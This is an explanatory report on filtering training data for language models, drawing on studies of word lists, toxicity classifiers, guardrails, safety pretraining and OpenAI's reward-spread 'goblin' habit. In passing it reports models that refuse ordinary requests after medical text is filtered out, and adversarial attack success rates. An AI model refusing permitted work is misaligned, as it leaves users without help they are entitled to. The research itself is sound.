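| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
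| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's list removed mentions of women at almost twice the rate of mentions of men. Both lists and the toxicity classifiers filtered out at least as large a share of mentions of women as of men of the same origin. C4's list removed a larger share of mentions of Western people than of post-colonial people, while Hatebase did the reverse. This fits the words each list matched most often, which were mostly sexual for C4's list, such as "porn" and "nude", and included "slave" and "blacks" for Hatebase.

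The rates are much lower than the 7.6% of pages that C4's list deleted, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentences containing a listed word, not whole pages. Another of the five most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's name. If the matching ignored capital letters, some sentences about men were deleted only because the man was named Dick, and the gap between women and men would be wider without them.

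Part of the gender gap comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the sentences that the lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it is not among the five most common for Western women overall. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material isn't necessarily bad, but point out that it also makes women rarer in the data.

The two quality filters removed more sentences about men than about women, but they can't replace a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those the other filters had marked as harmful. The benchmark covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't measure how the filters treat writing about private individuals or sentences that mention a group without naming anyone.

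### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to words for groups, such as "transgender" or names of nationalities. They compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, programs that check a finished model's inputs and outputs. For each group, the table gives the share of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
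|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

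Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates do not mean that C4's list deletes three quarters of everything written about transgender people. This is also why the list appears to flag about half of the sentences about men here, when it removed only about 2% of the mentions of men in the earlier benchmark.

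A filter can account for a larger share of the flagged sentences about one group than about another, even if it flags both groups equally often. Suppose a word list flags 20 of 1,000 sentences about group A and 20 of 1,000 about group B, and the other filters flag another 20 sentences about A but only 5 about B. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is then 50% for A (20 of 40) and 80% for B (20 of 25). The higher rate for transgender people could partly reflect the other filters flagging sentences about them less often. Hatebase in particular has few slurs against them.

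The guardrails weren't used to select the sentences, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them directly. But their results partly agree with those of C4's list, with kappas between 0.25 and 0.50. A group whose flagged sentences mostly contain sexual words will therefore tend to have high guardrail rates too, so the four systems that flag transgender people more often don't provide four independent pieces of evidence.

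The published rates also don't quite match the described method. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%. Some of the sentences must have come from outside the flagged set, or the researchers must have selected them with other settings.

### Central America

The figures for Central America are extreme enough to need an explanation, and Stranisci and colleagues don't give one. They don't report the number of sentences, but it can't be tiny, since a rate of 0.2% requires at least 400.

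An accidental match, such as a place name that resembles a listed word, is unlikely because two of the guardrails, which assess whole sentences, flagged over 95% of the same material. Dolma's classifier, trained on abusive comments, flagged only 8.1%, so the sentences are probably sexual without being hostile. They may come from pornographic or escort sites that sort content by nationality. The same pattern is weaker for East Asia, where C4's list flagged 82.2% and Qwen3Guard flagged 82.7%.

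Alternatively, one advertisement may appear hundreds of times with slight changes, which would explain why the rate is so close to 100%. Counting the distinct sentences and websites behind the figure would show whether either explanation is right. Until someone counts them, the figure is weak evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about Central America.

### What the annotators would have kept

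Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart, and one student objected that people with the condition would lose health information. Practical information was the most common reason for keeping a sentence (76 cases), followed by political viewpoints (54) and the representation of a group (37).

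The resulting precision of 11.5% is probably lower than the precision for flagged text as a whole. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which left clear cases, such as explicit pornography that every system flags, underrepresented. Two annotators from the same field are also too few to represent how people in general would judge, and their kappa was only 0.46. The researchers describe the exercise as a first pass.

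The result differs sharply from the hand check of C4, in which most deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual. Part of the reason is that Dodge and colleagues judged what a page was like, while the students weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, which could favor keeping a sexual text. The students wanted to keep some escort advertisements because sex workers would otherwise be less visible, and to remove others because they treated women as commodities. Measuring a filter's precision cannot settle a disagreement about which texts it should remove.

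### Whether to delete anyway

A defender of word lists can accept most of these findings and still argue for removing pornography. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* says its developers wanted fewer pornographic pages because such pages are much more likely to be shocking and sexist and often contain only buzzwords for search engines. If much of the web text that mentions lesbians is pornographic, a model trained on all of it may learn to associate lesbians with pornography. Deleting those pages would leave fewer mentions of lesbians but could improve how the text portrays them.

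A similar defense applies to dialect, since speakers of African American English lose little when a filter deletes a company's imitation of their slang. Deas and colleagues, who want the dialect better represented, warn that simply adding more text could spread caricatures or, if developers collect it without consent, expose private information. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. But such users still need a chatbot to understand the dialect, and in pretraining a model learns together to understand a way of writing and to produce it.

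Dodge and colleagues nevertheless recommend against using blocklists on web text. They argue that whether a word is offensive depends on the speaker and the situation, as with a slur that members of the insulted group use among themselves. Hateful text also often contains no listed word. They further object that people whose everyday vocabulary overlaps with the list lose more of their writing than others do. They call this an allocational harm, meaning that a system distributes a benefit unequally between groups.

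The same two errors occur in live moderation. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong et al., 2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch. On a medium setting, AutoMod blocked 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people, although Twitch's rules allow such uses. Even on the strictest setting, it caught only 22% of hateful messages. The paper traced both errors to AutoMod's reliance on slurs. This is only a parallel to keyword filtering of training data, because AutoMod uses machine learning and doesn't select training data.

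The defense supports removing pornography better than it supports using a word list to find it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an alternative, in which the developers blocked adult sites by web address only, using 4.6 million banned domains and a list of words to look for in the address. Citing the C4 audit, they rejected C4's approach because it removed too much legal and medical text. They rejected classifiers because these removed too much writing by minorities. Deas and colleagues found that 0.12% of RefinedWeb's pages fall in the African American class, about the same share as in C4 without the word list. The collections differ in many other ways, so the word list may not explain these figures.

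### From deleted text to trained models

These deletion rates describe the text, not the models trained on it. Dodge and colleagues also write that models trained on the filtered data will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, who will then benefit less from translation and search. That is plausible, but they trained no models to test it. The other audits of training data don't compare models trained with and without filtering either.

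Dodge and colleagues compare C4 with a finished model in one case, which concerns text the filters kept. They tested a model based on T5, which was trained on C4, with 294,000 questions that each asked it to choose between members of two ethnic groups. The model tended to link "Jewish" with positive descriptions and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The bias in the model matches the bias in the text, but the researchers say they have not shown that one caused the other.

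The link is even less certain for deleted text. C4 still contains about 280,000 pages in the African American class, which may be enough for a model to learn the dialect, especially if its developer adds other collections. But the loss may also matter more than it would for a common dialect, because there was so little text to begin with. An ablation could settle the question by training models on the two public versions of C4 and testing them on dialect text that native speakers have checked.

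## What toxicity filtering does to a trained model

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare ways of choosing pretraining data. They trained one on C4 filtered with its word list, one on C4 without that filter, and several on versions of C4 filtered by a toxicity classifier, so their results compare keyword and classifier filtering on the same text. They tested these models on toxicity but not on dialect.

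### How the experiments measure toxicity

Most of the experiments use *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continues each opening 25 times. The Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, then scores each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of about 0.5 or more counts as toxic. The experiments usually report the share of openings that get at least one toxic continuation.

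This is a strict test. If 2% of a model's continuations are toxic and spread evenly over the prompts, about 40% of the prompts will get at least one. The results also depend on how researchers sample continuations and on the version of Perspective, which can change. Figures from different studies are therefore not comparable.

### A word list and a classifier on the same text

Longpre and colleagues also measured how well each model recognizes toxicity. They fine-tuned each model on labeled examples, then had it score pairs of texts, one toxic and one harmless. The last column below shows how often the model gave the harmless text the higher toxicity score, averaged over four test sets.

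| Filter applied to C4 | Text removed | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| C4's word list | 21.4% | 31.8% | 74.7% | 12.7% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.7 | 14.2% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 12.5% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 24.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 12.7% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 39.2% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 15.7% |
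| Inverse classifier, removing the *least* toxic text | 7.8% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 9.9% |

The word list reduced toxic output by 25.6%, averaged over these two measures and a third that uses prompts about gender, race and religion. The classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, reduced it by 23.8% while removing a third less text. Results were similar on the Pile, a collection of books, papers, code and web pages. The list removed 29.3% of the text and reduced toxic output by 28.0%, while the classifier removed 19.3% and reduced toxic output by 26.7%.

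This comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because Perspective both selected the text to delete and scored the models' output. If Perspective fails to detect some kind of insult, that insult stays in the training data, and Perspective will probably miss it again when the model repeats it.

Every filter that removed toxic text also made the model worse at recognizing it. The model trained on data filtered with the word list misranked about a seventh more pairs, and fine-tuning on labeled examples did not close the gap. The inverse filter produced the best recognition and the most toxic output. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should favor recognition during pretraining and reduce toxic output by other means afterwards.

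That is good advice for a model meant to moderate a forum, but it is less convincing for a model released straight after pretraining, where a quarter less toxic output may well justify 1.6 percentage points more ranking errors. The size of the recognition loss is also uncertain, because the researchers trained only one model per setting. Their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test set, although the averages nearly agree.

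Filters with other aims can also change toxicity. A quality classifier that kept text resembling Wikipedia and books raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, probably in part because books score high on quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex.

### How much toxicity the word list leaves

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, started with the version of C4 already filtered with the word list. Their 1.4-billion-parameter baseline model still produced a toxic continuation for 44% of harmless prompts and 87% of toxic ones. They then filtered the data again with Perspective at three thresholds.

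| Documents kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (word list only) | 44% | 87% |
| 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 22% | 17% | 41% |

A classifier could therefore remove more than half of the remaining toxic output on harmless prompts, but only by deleting a large share of the collection. Output blocking did better without any retraining. The researchers let the baseline model write up to four continuations and used a second classifier, separate from Perspective, to choose an acceptable one. This reduced the rates to 5% and 31%, but it protects users only if whoever runs the model keeps the second classifier on.

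Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the continuations. The raters agreed that filtering reduced toxicity, but after strong filtering they judged most of the continuations with high Perspective scores to be harmless. For the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Part of the remaining toxicity in the table is therefore classifier error, and a developer who kept filtering to lower the score might mostly be removing mentions of gay people.

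*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* tested a filter that looks for views rather than words. Researchers at the company Cohere wrote short statements typical of racist and nationalist rhetoric, which they called trigger phrases. They attached each phrase to an excerpt from the start of a web page, and a model of 1.5 billion parameters calculated how probable the phrase was as a continuation. For a phrase t and an excerpt d, the score is

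log p(t | d)

The filter deletes a page if its score for any phrase is above −4. A racist slogan should be more probable after a racist page than after a recipe, even if the racist page contains no slurs.

The researchers first applied a blocklist, then a new filter that uses a trained model to score each document. The new filter removed another 3.7% of the data. Human evaluators judged only 9.4% of the documents it proposed for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. They judged another 5.9% of the proposed removals to be reporting on harmful views or arguing against them. Even so, models of 355 million parameters trained on the remaining text produced less toxic output than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered by the blocklist alone. Because the new filter relies on a trained model, its improvement over the blocklist is evidence about classifier filters.

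### The cost in general ability

The Cohere researchers also measured how much the blocklist alone reduced performance, using two models of 128 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 48.97% without the blocklist to 46.15% with it. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose by 10% on a collection of news sentences, from 73.1 to 80.4.

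The filtered model was worse at predicting even ordinary text. When the researchers removed test examples containing blocklisted words, the gap on LAMBADA stayed about the same and the gap in perplexity was still 10%. These results count against their suggestion that filtered models score lower because the benchmarks contain toxic text. More likely, the blocklist deleted useful writing or simply left less text to learn from.

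Longpre and colleagues also have trouble separating the effect of their classifier filters from the effect of training on less data. When the filters removed 14%, 24% and 39% of C4, average performance on question answering fell by 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, and the researchers say the smaller amount of data may be responsible. But the inverse filter improved question answering by 1.7% even though it removed 8% of the text, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

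Filtering out toxic text also leaves less training data, and deleting the same amount of harmless text helps separate the two effects. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) made this comparison using a very small training collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the model's social bias and slightly reduced its performance. Deleting an equal number of non-toxic sentences reduced performance by the same amount but did not reduce bias as much. In this experiment, the performance loss came from having less text, and the improvement in bias came from removing toxicity. When a large model instead rewrote the toxic sentences in milder language, performance improved slightly but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced biases of its own.

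The experiment tests removing toxic sentences, not filtering with a word list that also deletes medical and legal pages. It also measures bias, which may not change in the same way as toxic output.

### Text by and about minorities

Welbl and colleagues compared how filtering affected a model's predictions on different kinds of text. They used the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic ones. This means the probability of the correct token fell on average by a factor of about 1.2 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

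The loss also rose unevenly across groups. The baseline model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After classifier filtering, the model did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the baseline model had predicted best. The loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, although the baseline model was already much worse on the African American English tweets (5.53 against 4.77).

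These results support the prediction that Dodge and colleagues made from their audit of deleted pages, but don't test it for the word list, because the baseline's training data had already been filtered with that list. The extra harm came from filtering with Perspective. Longpre and colleagues trained the models that could test the prediction for the list, but they report only toxicity results for the word-filtered one.

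Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger differences with other methods. They either fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, an already trained model, on non-toxic comments or steered its output with a second model. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. At the strongest setting of another, perplexity on African American English was almost 400 times that on White-aligned English, up from about three times before steering. Xu and colleagues attribute these differences to the labeled comments that all these methods use, where text with minority dialect or identity words is labeled toxic unusually often. Any filter trained on such labels would have the same problem, but the sizes of these effects would not carry over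 because these methods left the pretraining data unfiltered.

A bias can also have little effect on loss, so a small gap in loss is only weak evidence of fairness, although a large gap is evidence of bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if output blocking accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, it can't raise the loss per token by more than −(ln ε)/n for texts of n tokens. If ε is 1% and the texts are 100 tokens long, the limit is 0.046, even if the blocked texts are exactly those that mention women. The proof doesn't cover training filters, but the researchers think the same caution applies to them.

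### The argument for keeping some toxic text

If filtering weakens a model's ability to recognize toxicity, it might also make the model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) base this argument on how models seem to store concepts. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A developer can make the output less toxic by pushing the activations away from the toxic direction, a technique called steering.

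The difficulty is that a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing along one also disturbs others. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and define it, for a concept i with a direction vᵢ of length 1, as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. With N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)). The researchers trained a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which this limit is 0.43. When they made some concepts rare in the training data, those concepts became more entangled than the rest, and adding examples reduced the difference. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little of it will have a more entangled toxic direction, and steering with that direction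 will do more damage to other concepts.

They then trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus a growing share of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. This experiment tests the effect of *adding* toxic text to fairly clean data, rather than filtering it out. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with one whose data was 10% 4chan, after various corrections. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from RealToxicityPrompts. The other columns show the loss on ordinary web text. DPO (direct preference optimization) is post-training on pairs of better and worse answers.

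| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

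Without correction, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the C4 model. After any of the corrections it is less toxic, and the DPO result is striking because the two models have almost the same loss. The steering results are less clear because strong steering damages the 4chan model much more. A fair comparison is between strong steering of the C4 model and medium steering of the 4chan model, which give similar losses. The toxicity scores are then 13.3 for the C4 model and 14.3 for the 4chan model, so the 4chan model no longer has an advantage. On ToxiGen, a second set of prompts that concern minority groups, the same comparison still favors the 4chan model, which scores 8.2 against 19.8 for the C4 model.

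The benefit also has a limit, since toxicity under steering was lowest with 10% 4chan and rose again with larger shares. In a test with 200 adversarial prompts designed to force harmful answers, 38.5% of attacks succeeded against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the strongly steered C4 model. With so few prompts, that difference could be chance.

For a developer deciding whether to drop a word list, the main problem with this evidence is the amount of toxic data used. Perspective classifies about 0.6% of C4's documents and 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents as toxic, so switching off a filter would add far less toxicity than taking a tenth of the data from 4chan. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary unfiltered web text is enough to produce the benefit. The argument also assumes that the steering stays in place, but anyone who downloads the model's parameters can leave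 it out and use the model that scored 46.1.

### Evidence for and against the mechanism

Part of the proposed mechanism is well supported. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text were better at recognizing toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier built on the activations of their most heavily filtered model was slightly worse, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.73 instead of 0.78. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on their models' activations, and those for the model trained with 25% 4chan data were more accurate, but only by about one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues put more weight on the few parts of the model where accuracy was highest, because steering acts only on those parts.

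It is less certain that clearer recognition leads to better behavior. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the assumption that harmful material in training data should come with an explanation. They scored web pages with trained models and had another model rewrite the harmful ones. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They also added examples of refusals and put a special tag in harmful passages, so that a program could steer generation away from continuations where the model predicted the tag. Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but the tag directly uses the model's ability to recognize harmful text, and it requires keeping some of that text in the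 data.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied only when the interventions began. Starting earlier made the model separate safe and harmful text more cleanly in its internal representations. Yet with ordinary sampling, the most robust models were often those trained only on safe text for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining. Starting the interventions immediately worked better when the sampling method took safety into account. So a clear representation of harm seems to help when a later procedure uses it, but doesn't make the model behave well by itself. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their 4chan model was worse until it was corrected.

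Results from medical text suggest a limit to the argument that a model must know a subject to refuse it properly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used classifiers to remove medical text from pretraining, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. When they filtered out whole documents, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, which fits the argument. But when they hid only the medical tokens, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones.

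According to Rathi and Radford, the difference arises because a model can refuse medical questions just by detecting vocabulary that was rare in its training data, while toxic sentences mostly consist of words that also appear in harmless text. To recognize toxicity, the model has to learn how people combine those words, which requires examples. If this is right, the case for keeping some bad data is stronger for insults than for specialist knowledge.

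### Whether filtering is still needed for general ability

Developers also filter web text because much of it is badly written, repetitive or meaningless. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether these quality filters still help when compute is plentiful. They applied five filters to samples of Common Crawl, the raw web archive that C4 also comes from, and kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models of many sizes on the filtered and unfiltered samples, repeating the data as often as was useful.

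Nearly all the filters improved the smallest models. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens than on any of the filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models after enough training, presumably because words such as "France" and "Paris" still occurred together.

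To explain this, Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text with separate components, while a small one has to use the same components for both. In their simplified mathematical model, a network must learn k unrelated tasks with a limited capacity r. It can learn them all without interference if r is at least k, but if r is too small, the tasks compete and the error rises. The account of entanglement also attributes interference to limited capacity.

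For the full 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, the researchers project that unfiltered text would become better training data than filtered text once training uses around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The projection extrapolates a long way, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

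None of the five filters targets toxicity. One uses a word list, but to *keep* pages that contain at least two common words such as "the" and "with". More importantly, the study measures success mainly by loss on three collections of text. A model's score on this measure doesn't get worse if it learns to predict abuse in abusive contexts, or better if it never swears. The study also doesn't include post-training or examine what the models write when prompted.

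The result therefore weakens the argument for deleting toxic text to make a model more capable, but not the argument for deleting it to change the model's behavior. If anything, it suggests that behavior filters lose more useful text than they seemed to. If a sufficiently large model can learn something useful from almost any page, then every page a word list deletes by mistake is a small loss that more compute won't recover. Large models that tolerate junk in their data can still learn unwanted behavior from it. Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen to learn that claim.

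## Removing a verbal habit learned in post-training

A keyword filter should suit a verbal habit better than almost any other target, because the habit consists of using particular words that the filter can search for. In April 2026, OpenAI described how its models had picked up a habit of saying "goblin" and how the company tried to get rid of it.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked the investigators to check those words too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger increase. The Hacker News user pants2 complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that the word appeared in almost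 every conversation, in phrases such as "legal goblins".

Most of the mentions came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instruction told the model to be playful, enthusiastic about science and never too serious. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all the other settings together. The instruction explains part of this difference, but the habit also grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training as well.

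The company had taught its models the Nerdy personality through reinforcement learning, using a reward designed to encourage it. To check this reward, the company compared answers to the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing either word. This doesn't show that the words themselves raised the score, since answers containing them were probably more playful in other ways too. Whether they did makes little difference to the trained model, because training makes all the words in a high-scoring answer more likely, including those that didn't raise its score.

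OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Yet as mentions rose during training under that instruction, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior, and it describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit:

1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain "goblin".
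3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model says "goblin" more readily, even in settings where no reward ever favored it.

OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so the fourth step could have contributed to the habit. It is less clear how much it did, because the company apparently saw the habit spread during reinforcement learning, before anyone had reused the answers.

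The habit also spread less evenly in everyday use than in training. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) cites OpenAI's chart of the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 453% under Cynical, but hardly changed under Professional and Efficient. Presumably the instructions for a sober style kept the habit from showing under those two.

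### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. In training, it removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered out data that contained them. The discovery came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. When employees tried that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they noticed the goblins immediately. The company then added a line to the tool's standing instructions that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (Willison, 2026).

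A keyword filter can't make an exception for legitimate uses of a word. When OpenAI looked for other overused creatures, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A blocklist that included "frog" would mostly have deleted answers that were about frogs.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose two measures that can quantify the problem. For a given expression, let I be the share of a model's responses that contain it, and U the share in which a reader judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. The precision of the expression as a blocklist entry is then

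precision = U / I

If 40 of 100,000 answers contain "frog" and readers object to six of them, the keyword's precision is 15%. A simple search can count the answers that contain the word, but people have to read them to count the objectionable ones. A badly chosen keyword does less damage when filtering fine-tuning data than when filtering pretraining data, since a model that loses a few example answers about frogs was still trained on web text about them. OpenAI doesn't report which words it filtered or whether it deleted whole examples.

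### What the case leaves open

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the filter achieved, because the company changed the reward as well as the data and published no ablation. Separating the two effects would have required four otherwise identical models, one for each combination of reward kept or removed and data filtered or unfiltered.

Retiring the Nerdy personality is the only measure whose separate effect is visible. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often once Nerdy was removed from the menu, although the model itself had not changed. GPT-5.5 then mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered Nerdy. Withdrawing the worst setting therefore did not keep the habit out of the next model. The increase could have come from the reward, the reused answers or both.

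### A controlled copy of the habit

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated part of the loop with small open models. They had Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 varied requests as a nerdy, playful mentor who always mentions goblins. They kept only the answers that contained the word, which is a keyword filter in reverse. Then they fine-tuned models on those answers, without using a reward. Some of the training used no special prompt, and some used a prompt that assigned the model a persona. The table shows how often the resulting models mentioned goblins, averaged over three persona prompts.

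| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without, then with a persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first row shows that stored answers are enough to create the habit, so creature words in fine-tuning data are worth removing. In the second row, the habit stayed almost entirely within the persona, whereas at OpenAI it spread beyond the Nerdy setting. The third row offers a possible explanation. Once a model had learned to mention goblins without a persona, further training under a persona also raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 percentage points.

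If large models behave in the same way, filtering creature words out of ordinary fine-tuning data also helps to confine whatever a personality reward teaches later. The confinement would probably still be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems under a persona, then measured how often the models confirmed wrong answers. The gap in this rate between the persona prompt and other prompts was 20.7 points, but only 7.4 points when the model had first learned the unrelated goblin habit.

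The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may be less likely to keep a behavior within such boundaries. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a reward meant to make a model avoid certain ingredients when speaking as itself and name them when speaking about others. The model learned to include the banned ingredients almost everywhere. That experiment also trained only a small add-on to a model, so neither study establishes what happened in ChatGPT.

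Zhao and colleagues mostly confined a model's habit of mentioning goblins to the prompt used in training, without deleting any training data. When they trained Qwen3-4B under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Mixing in answers that the original model had given without a system prompt cut the rate under other prompts to 4.0%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 62.7%. A developer who wants a character to mention goblins, but not the assistant, might prefer this method to a filter, which would remove the habit from both.

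### Why a filter can't offset a reward

A standard idealization of reinforcement learning shows what happens if a developer filters the data but keeps the reward. Suppose an answer that contains "goblin" earns an extra reward δ over an otherwise equal answer, and that training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, with strength β. If training runs until the model has found the best balance between the two,

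odds of "goblin" after training = odds before training × e^(δ/β)

The filter lowers the odds before the reward is applied, and the reward determines how much they are then multiplied. If goblins appear in 1 of 1,000 of a model's answers and δ/β is 3, the reward multiplies the odds by about 20, which raises the rate to about 1 in 50. If a filter on the fine-tuning data had cut the starting rate to 1 in 10,000, the final rate would be about 1 in 500. That is a tenth of the final rate without the filter, but still twice the unfiltered model's rate before the reward.

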